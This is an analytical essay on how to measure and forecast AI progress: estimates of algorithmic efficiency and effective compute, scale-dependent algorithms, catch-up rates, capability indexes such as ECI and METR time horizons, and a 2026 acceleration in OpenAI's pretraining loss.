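The estimate depends heavily on k, as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show. They score 2.09 and 2.65, a difference of 0.56. To make up that difference, compute alone would have to grow 28-fold with the average k, 16-fold with the k from LLaMA 2, and more than 100-fold with the k from LLaMA 3.1. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so by this method its efficiency advantage must be even larger than these multiples. But some of that advantage comes from the extra computation GPT-5 uses for each answer, which C doesn't include.

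### Catching up with an old capability

Predicting when AI will do something new requires the rate of progress at the frontier, meaning how much improved methods add to the largest training runs. The speed of catch-up is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. It is the rate needed to predict when a small company or a terrorist group could train a model as capable as today's best.

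The two rates can differ because new methods may not reduce compute by the same factor at every level of capability, and because developers can learn from existing models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of BERT's training compute. The usual accounting includes only the compute used to train the small model, not the compute used to train the larger one. Distillation is much less useful at the frontier because no stronger model exists to learn from.

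Catch-up can look fast for other reasons too. Once a test is public, later developers can tune their models to it. And if the first model to reach a given level used compute inefficiently, almost any competent successor will seem to show rapid progress.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates this rate directly. Scher combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each capability level, Scher fitted a line through the models that had each reached it with less compute than any before. The weighted average of the slopes was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60×, which means the compute needed to reach a given capability level halves every two months. The median slope was 16× a year. According to Epoch AI, Scher's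 overall guess was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

The choice of rate greatly changes how quickly a capability is expected to spread. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and a smaller developer can afford 10²⁴. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the smaller developer has to wait more than four years. At 16-fold the wait is 20 months, and at 60-fold it is a little over a year.

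A third quantity is the falling price of using AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had been dropping five- to tenfold a year. It estimated algorithmic progress at about threefold a year after restricting the data to open models, to control for competition, and dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026, prices for a given level of AI performance were falling faster than those for any other transformative technology in history.

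The match between this threefold figure and the threefold from language-model scaling laws seems to be a coincidence. The price figure describes the cost of running models, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* plausibly explains most of it by the distillation of large models into small ones.

### Which rate to use

Estimates of training efficiency rose in 2025, partly because researchers began to count gains that improve test scores but not loss. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) put overall algorithmic progress at about 4.5-fold a year, and progress on loss alone at somewhat under threefold. The compute-slowdown model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker gave a figure of threefold a year. The table lists the main estimates. I derived two of them from multi-year totals and rounded the results.

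| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image models with equal scores | 1.7× | not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Scaling law with a time term | 2.8× | 1.8–5.3×, later 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) | Judgement | 4.5× | not given |
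| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability scores and known compute | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI (2025) | Catch-up at fixed scores | 16× (median) | 2–200× around a guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Patel and Han (2026) | Small training experiments | 1.9× | not given |

The tenfold figure is Ho's best guess after reviewing the other estimates, and Ho suggests it might change from one day to the next. It is higher than most of the table because it covers post-training, which the older estimates largely miss. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that capability gains increasingly come from this stage. There is little evidence on its efficiency. Epoch AI found in 2025 that early reasoning models were worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute on some science and mathematics tests, but that was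 a single improvement, and nobody outside the companies has enough data to turn such improvements into an annual rate. An annual rate above threefold seems likely for the frontier as a whole, though the small-scale experiments are a reason not to be confident of tenfold.

All these figures may also be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss depends on compute as well as methods, so this doesn't give a new estimate of A's growth. But a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

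To get from annual rates to effective compute, multiply the growth of C by the growth of A. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 3.6 × 3 = 10.8-fold in one year and 10.8² ≈ 117-fold in two. In orders of magnitude, compute contributes 1.1 over the two years and efficiency 1.0, for a total of 2.1 after rounding. With compute growth held at 3.6-fold, other values for efficiency give very different totals:

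| Efficiency gain per year | Growth of effective compute in two years | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 52-fold | 1.7 |
| 3× | 117-fold | 2.1 |
| 10× | 1,300-fold | 3.1 |
| 50× | 32,400-fold | 4.5 |

Uncertainty about compute matters far less. Our World in Data estimates that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Combined with a threefold efficiency gain each year, that rate gives a 166-fold increase over two years, or 2.2 orders of magnitude.

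Redwood Research estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3.5. On exams where the spread of human scores is known, GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher. This suggests a gain of roughly one standard deviation per order of magnitude, though the error bars are wide. At that rate, two years of progress would raise scores by about two standard deviations with a threefold efficiency gain and three with a tenfold gain.

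Squaring an annual rate also assumes that last year's gains still apply to this year's models and tasks. If one year's improvement helps only with recalling facts and the next year's helps only with long programming jobs, no task benefits from both, so the squared rate overstates progress on each.

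## Does effective compute mean the same at every scale?

Writing effective compute as A × C assumes that better methods multiply small and large compute budgets by the same factor. If the factor depends on the budget, A is not a single number, and a claim that algorithms have become ten times as efficient is incomplete without the scale at which it holds.

### One innovation, many factors

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text. The Transformers ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each design they fitted a curve to the lowest loss achieved at each level of compute:

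Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Above the floor of 1.9, ten times more compute cuts the loss by about 19% for a Transformer but only 14% for an LSTM, so the gap between the designs widens as budgets grow. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given Transformer. These are approximate values, calculated from the rounded constants above:

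| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6× |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 40× |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²² | 500× |
| 10²³ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 8,000× |

The innovation is the same in every row. Only the first row lies within the range of the LSTM experiments, and the others come from extending the curves.

Most of the other changes they tested did not behave this way. For example, they built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four later refinements, such as the newer method of encoding word order. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, and its exponent was almost the same (0.093 against 0.089), so this advantage stays roughly constant as budgets grow.

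The second big scale-dependent change was a correction to the balance between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction brings almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but a gain of about sevenfold at 10²³ and about 18-fold at 10²⁴.

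They estimate that all the changes together made methods 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, at the compute typical of notable models in 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for nearly nine-tenths of that gain, counted in orders of magnitude. The scaling-law estimate behind the "threefold a year" figure implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

### Measured from where?

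Frontier training budgets grew about 4.2-fold a year. If an innovation's advantage grows with the budget, researchers who compare each year's models with an old design will measure more algorithmic progress every year, even if nobody has invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that compute growth, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured gains.

They illustrate this with a sequence of ever-larger modern Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each fragment of text. The same models' algorithmic efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, which they assume need twice as much compute as the mixture-of-experts models at every scale. MIRI's catch-up estimate has a related problem, since its rate depends on the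 capability level chosen.

Changing the reference date can therefore change the ratio between two models' effective compute, not just rescale every model's by a common factor. This can also change the number of orders of magnitude between today and a given milestone.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) compares efficiency gains with and without growth in compute. Using figures from an earlier version of the LSTM study, it finds that efficiency improves 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute budgets, doubling about every 7 months. With budgets fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it improves only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

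These numbers are uncertain. The experiments were small, with the final runs taking three days on eight chips, and Epoch AI objects that projecting them to 10²³ FLOP means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The total is also very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. If that difference were 25% larger or smaller, the 3,360-fold gain could be anything from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves pinned to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Engineers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers, and LSTMs might scale better with similar care. In all these variants, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress.

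There are omissions in both directions. Forethought cites studies in which the mixture-of-experts gain is well above twofold and grows with compute, which would make scale dependence stronger. It also cites evidence that filtering training data helps small models but eventually harms large ones, so some gains shrink with scale. Scale dependence also can't explain all the progress in capabilities. Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is the likelier cause.

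### Algorithms that wait for hardware

In most estimates, A is the rise in capability that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the economic growth that added labour and capital don't explain.

A residual contains whatever the accounting leaves out, including mistakes in the compute estimates. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, objects to calling this residual "algorithmic progress" and argues that most of it comes from better data. The name matters for forecasting because a company can buy better data or have AI systems produce it, and neither may follow the same trend as research on architectures.

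The residual also depends on the assumed relationship between algorithms and compute. Writing Y for capability, the standard model is

Y = A × C

so A is simply Y divided by C. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues offer a deliberately extreme alternative:

Y = min(A, C) × C

Here min(A, C) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms help only until A reaches C, and after that they are of no use until somebody adds compute. Suppose C is 100 in some convenient unit:

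| Algorithms (A) | Compute (C) | Capability, standard model | Capability, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

In the third row, the alternative has stalled at C². In the fourth, doubling the hardware quadruples capability, because it also makes usable the algorithms that the old hardware could not exploit. The two models give identical results as long as A is below C, so a good fit to past data is not evidence for one over the other. They differ only when A exceeds C, which is what would happen if AI systems took over research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. In the standard model, capability would then keep rising for as long as the automated researchers kept finding improvements, whereas in the alternative they would soon run out of improvements that the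 existing chips could exploit.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho similarly argues that existing models of a software-only feedback loop leave out the growth of training runs as a source of software progress, so they attribute to research effort gains that partly came from hardware. He now considers such a loop less likely, but still possible.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the pessimistic reading. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they knew their budgets were growing, an example of what economists call directed technical change. Researchers with a fixed budget would have had no incentive to look for methods that need a thousand times more compute, and no way to test them. AI systems told to make the most of fixed hardware might search for methods that suit small runs, as academic groups already do.

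Forethought also argues that scale dependence could even raise the estimate for fixed hardware. If each new level of compute opens up its own set of possible improvements, researchers whose budgets stopped growing at 10³² FLOP might find many that nobody could have noticed at 10²⁷. This is speculative, but the historical rate of algorithmic progress comes from a period when budgets grew 4.2-fold a year, so it is weak evidence about progress under fixed budgets. The actual rate could be higher or lower.

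### When the old method never gets there

A compute-equivalent gain exists only if the old method can match the new one given enough compute. If the old method levels off before then, Gundlach and colleagues call the gain undefined, or say informally that the old method needs infinite compute.

Reinforcement learning often runs into this. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a model's pass rate follows an S-shaped curve. With the symbols changed slightly:

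P = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

P₀ is the pass rate before this training, C is the compute spent on it, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible improvement, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. P_max is the pass-rate ceiling, which differs between training methods.

When two methods have different performance ceilings, a forecaster could honestly report very different gains in effective compute depending on the target. For example, an old method might have a ceiling of 50% and a new one a ceiling of 60%, with both starting from zero and having the same C_mid and a B of 1. The old method then needs three times as much compute as the new one to reach 45%, 11 times as much to reach 49% and 101 times as much to reach 49.9%. It never reaches 51%, so there is no gain to report for that target.

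Many well-known adjustments were ordinary efficiency gains that changed how quickly training approached its ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling, so a compute-equivalent gain still makes sense for them. Model size had a bigger effect. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that summarises the study, a much larger mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

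Reinforcement learning may also need a capable model to start from. A model that never succeeds never receives a reward, and Millidge attributes part of the recent breakthrough to base models now being good enough to succeed sometimes. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. Nobody has published a curve showing how the value of this training changes with scale, so this part of the case for scale dependence is still mostly suggestive.

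Expert data can also raise the ceiling on a model's performance. If the old dataset contains no worked solutions in some specialty, and no reliable way to check answers, longer training on it may never supply what is missing. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists data and the quality of the answer-checker among the factors that can change how well a model can ultimately perform, while choices such as the loss function mainly affect how quickly it gets there. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly treats reinforcement learning and the ability to handle images as changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

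That goes a little too far for reasoning models, since a small one can match a larger model that lacks reasoning training, which allows a comparison. The tenfold estimate for early reasoning models comes from such a comparison in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. But the result varied between benchmarks, and the method required pairs of models that differ only in reasoning training. It isn't clear that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning added.

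Distillation causes a different problem. A method that achieves the same capability with less compute should also achieve more capability with the same compute, but distilling a developer's best model only reduces the compute needed for the same capability.

Longer reasoning at run time gives the clearest real example. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, GPT-4o's time horizon levelled off at around ten minutes, however much text the model was allowed to produce, while GPT-5's peaked at over two hours. GPT-5 looked slightly more expensive to use than GPT-4o on ten-minute tasks. On two-hour tasks its advantage was practically infinite, because no affordable amount of extra reasoning would bring GPT-4o up to that level. This simplifies somewhat, since models have some chance of success at every task length. The AI Futures model counts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as four orders of magnitude of effective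 compute. That may be a reasonable average, but it can't be converted into a fixed amount of run-time computation.

A new paradigm could make each order of magnitude of compute represent even more progress. If each doubling of compute under a new method raised capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today, progress worth ten orders of magnitude on the old scale would take about three and a third doublings, or one order of magnitude on the new scale. Both figures would be correct, so a forecast of "ten more orders of magnitude" would mean little unless it named the paradigm.

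### Short steps near the frontier

Effective compute can still work over short distances if the reference method is recent. Transformers and LSTMs have curves with very different slopes, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The modern and retro Transformers have nearly parallel curves, so the same increase changes the modern version's advantage by only about 11%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in A.

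A company's year-on-year comparison, as in Davidson's example, can therefore give a useful number if last year's methods can still reach the same result with more compute. The company would need scaling curves for both sets of methods at several compute budgets near the frontier, with the same tests and the same allowance for run-time reasoning. Outsiders don't have these curves. Ho and colleagues considered whether better methods change the slope k in their formula as well as the offset b, but left this for future work because checking it would require comparing capability gains at fixed budgets of very different sizes. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for efficiency estimates at several scales because their own calculation treats algorithms and training compute as interchangeable.

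Forecasters can chain such yearly comparisons into a longer series, but the total gain will differ from one measured against a single old method. The chained total includes the gain the Transformer brought at the compute budgets of the time, which is much smaller than the gain it would bring over the old method at today's budgets.

This defence is much stronger for a requirement of one or two orders of magnitude than for the eleven in Cotra's medium-horizon estimate, because nobody knows whether 2020 algorithms would have kept improving with that much more compute.

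## Can capability itself be the measure?

Capability scores depend only on what a model can do, so they don't require estimating what old methods would have done with more compute. Forecasters in 2026 mostly use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and pretraining loss. All three rank models in a broadly sensible order. But a claim that AI is moving "twice as fast" as before usually also depends on a step of a given size meaning the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which is less clear.

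### Putting models and benchmarks on one line

A single benchmark covers a short range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%, so it can't separate models at either end. Ho and colleagues get a longer scale by joining benchmarks together. They assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

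Results from models tested on several benchmarks put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose model M scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, both with an α of 1. M is then one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. If model N scores 50% on the hard benchmark and model P scores 50% on the easy one, N is two units more capable than P, although they have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues fit all their results at once, choosing the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

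The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every α. In the original paper, an easy benchmark called WinoGrande has a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. In the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These are 0.84 apart in the paper's units, so one unit is about 24 index points. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian version of the model, which gives better-justified error ranges, according to Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

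Ho and colleagues found that the best score rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 index points, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units. The rise was close to linear even though the formula uses neither dates nor compute. Over a longer period, the rise is not linear. Epoch AI estimates that it became 90% faster in April 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a rise of 14 points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

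Individual scores show the same pattern. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored less than one point more almost a year later. Gemini 3 Pro then reached 154 in November 2025. The early scores are much less certain. GPT-4's error range is 115 to 133, compared with 152 to 158 for Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Stewart describes as above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra. That is 20 points more than Gemini 3 Pro scored a year earlier, although the change of method makes the comparison rough.

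A record also combines companies that may be moving at different speeds. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, attributes the 2024 break to OpenAI, whose models began improving faster and then held the record for a while. Anthropic's models had a break of similar size only in late 2025, visible in both the public index and Anthropic's internal version.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

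To measure time horizons, METR gives people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits another S-shaped curve, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

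METR's curve has the same shape as the ECI's, but the ECI infers a task's difficulty from how well models do, while METR bases it on how long people need. METR's result is therefore in a unit that outsiders can understand. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure describes how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them much sooner.

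Time horizons had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. At that pace, they would grow eightfold in a year, taking the 2025 figure to about 39 hours.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time stays the same if an error multiplies every horizon by the same amount, but not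 if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one likely case of the latter, in which METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

Longer tasks make all of this harder, largely because they are expensive to time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR needs many more tasks that take between 16 hours and five days, because a test suite without them can't measure the strongest models. It also points out that METR does not test Claude Code or Codex, the programs through which many engineers use these models. It argues that much of the practical improvement during 2025 came from such programs, so a score for the model alone would miss it.

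In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added more open-ended tasks and some that take people far longer, though METR had to estimate how long. It also introduced the METR Capability Index (MCI), which summarises a model's performance in a single modelled score, as the ECI does.

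Some of the new tasks called for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so recent training may have raised coding and mathematics scores much more than the ability to choose a research direction. A task suite made mostly of checkable problems would then overstate general progress, and adding judgement tasks would lower the measured pace even though the models had not changed.

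### How well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, so it needs no questions or human baselines. At each point in the text, a tester records the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. The loss for that fragment is minus the logarithm of the probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one tenth gives 2.3. The tester then averages the losses over the whole text.

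Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so people also call the loss "log-perplexity". Lower is better for both. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that prediction loss is the measure to watch. Prediction is mathematically equivalent to compression, since a better predictor can store a text in fewer bits. Pachocki thinks most other AI techniques use the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor. Loss also stays useful for longer than ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI could test every model from GPT-3.5 onward on the same text, whereas an exam hard enough for the newest models would have been useless for the oldest.

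The main gap in pretraining loss as a measure is reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on that stage at all. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI. At 14 points a year, that 22-point difference is more than a year and a half of progress on the ECI.

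### Why equal steps may not be equal amounts

Like exam marks, a capability scale can put models in the right order and still space them wrongly. Suppose a new model comes out every year and gains one point each time on scale X. Scale Y is the square of X, and scale Z is its square root:

| Year | Scale X | Scale Y | Scale Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.73 |
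| 4 | 4 | 16 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 2.24 |

All the scales rank the models in the same order, but the change in the pace of progress depends on the scale. The pace is steady on X. On Y it has tripled, from 3 points in the first year to 9 in the last. On Z it has fallen by more than 40%.

Benchmark results can't show which of two capability scales, X or its square Y, has equal steps. If the ECI's S-curve fits the data on scale X, then taking the square root of each Y value before applying the same curve predicts every score equally well. X has the simpler formula, which is a reason to use it but not evidence that its steps are equal amounts of ability. The same question arises with time horizons. Growth from one hour to two to four, over equal periods, is a straight line on a logarithmic chart and an accelerating curve on an ordinary one.

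Real data can be sensitive to spacing too. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a capability scale from benchmark results to track the price of AI at constant quality. That price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Zhu then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination because their questions may have leaked into training data. The rankings barely changed, with an agreement of 0.998, but the measured rate moved by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of its original size. Checking only whether the ranking was stable would not have detected this change.

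*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It instead fits a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so tasks in this range were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

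GPT-4o's horizon of around ten minutes lies in the flat range, while GPT-5's, at over two hours, lies beyond it. So METR's chart probably overstates how much models improved while they were crossing that range. The later acceleration could still be real. If the earlier gains required little improvement in the models, a correction would lower the earlier pace and make the acceleration bigger.

Loss comes closer to having equal steps because it measures information, which has a natural unit. Each fall of 0.1 in loss cuts perplexity by the same percentage. But a model may save one unit of information by learning a common phrase and another by learning to follow a proof, and both lower the average loss equally. A forecaster who knew next year's loss exactly would therefore still have to guess what the model could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, pointed out that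 nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss.

### What a change of scale can't do

The objection has limits, because a sudden doubling in the rate of progress shows up on both scales. Suppose Y is the square of X, and progress on X suddenly doubles from one point a year to two just as the best model reaches a score of 3. Near that score, a small gain on X produces a gain about six times as large on Y, so progress on Y jumps from about 6 points a year to about 12. The same holds for any smooth change of scale, because the conversion rate is the same just before the doubling as just after it.

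A sudden break in the trend is much better evidence of a change in speed than a gradual bend, because the choice of scale alone can produce a gradual bend but not a sudden break. In practice the two are harder to tell apart. Researchers have only a few models each year, so they estimate the speed on each side of a break by averaging over long periods, and a gradual bend can look like a sudden break.

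Epoch AI estimates that AI progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024 on the ECI and by 40% in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. If the logarithm of the time horizon were a linear function of the ECI, the dates and sizes would match. Neither the dates nor the sizes match, though both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, and noise could account for much of the difference. Together, the measures are better evidence that progress accelerated in 2024 than of how much it accelerated.

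### Agreement between measures, and with the outside world

Defenders of capability scores can point out that measures built in different ways tend to agree. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to find a formula that converts capability into time horizon, then tested it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was only 62%. The time horizon doubles with about every 4.5-point rise in ECI, so a steady gain of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of just under four months, which is close to METR's own figure.

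This is decent evidence that the two scales measure something in common, but weaker evidence that they measure general ability. Both rely heavily on coding and other tasks with checkable answers. Developers also train for these tasks, so both scales could accelerate at the same time because training had moved towards the tests. The WeirdML index, which showed no acceleration in 2024, and METR's judgement tasks give this worry some support.

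A single number also hides differences between companies. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Gemini models showed the reverse. If the index contained more coding tests, Anthropic would appear to progress faster.

The evidence is less favourable to a stronger defence, that the scores predict outcomes outside the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

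Extrapolation probably accounts for part of this. The formula above converts Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 into a 50% horizon of roughly 125 hours, or about three working weeks, but it rests on models whose horizons were no more than a few hours. Real projects are also messier than test tasks, with unclear goals and colleagues to consult. If that only divided every horizon by 33, the doubling time would stay the same. Naam's more damaging finding is that the gap widened from June to October 2026, when OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did. Staff may have given better models harder work, which would hold the internal figure down, but the benchmark doubling time is still not a reliable measure of how fast AI takes over real projects.

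Ho and colleagues suggest reading the ECI more modestly, by counting in familiar jumps between models. By their numbers, o1-mini was about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. People who have used both models have some sense of what that means but, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, much less sense of what two more such jumps would bring.

### The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss

The sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss on its own code comes from a series covering 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, that the company published in November 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the series, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. With natural logarithms, these rates mean that perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. On the fitted lines, loss fell further in the nine months after the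 break than in the three-plus years before it.

The factor of seven is not precise. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a range of fourfold to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend. Even a fourfold acceleration is a sharp break, but the ECI and the MCI show no break at that time.

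A smooth change of scale can't remove a break, so loss and the two indexes can't all measure the same underlying quantity on different scales unless the break is an error or the indexes are too noisy to show it. Noise could hide a small change but seems unlikely to hide one this large. Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier ECI trend, which might mean that this trend has begun to bend too, but the score came nine months after the break and from a different company's model.

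Mowshowitz notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Their ECI scores were about 126 and 152. Most of that 26-point gain therefore came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, and almost none came from better prediction of text. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

### Is the break real?

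The measurement could be flawed. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into fragments before the model reads it. If the new one cuts text into longer fragments, each fragment is harder to predict, so the average loss per fragment goes up even if the model is no worse. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

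An uncorrected change could have hidden real progress around 2024, making the early line too flat and the break too large. But it couldn't explain why loss fell so fast in 2026, unless OpenAI changed something else then. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

The choice of text is another possible cause. Recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code might exaggerate their general improvement. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) provides some evidence against this. It measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements correlated strongly, and the main result changed little whichever one was used. However, the study tested other developers'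 models, and OpenAI's own codebase may be less typical than public code.

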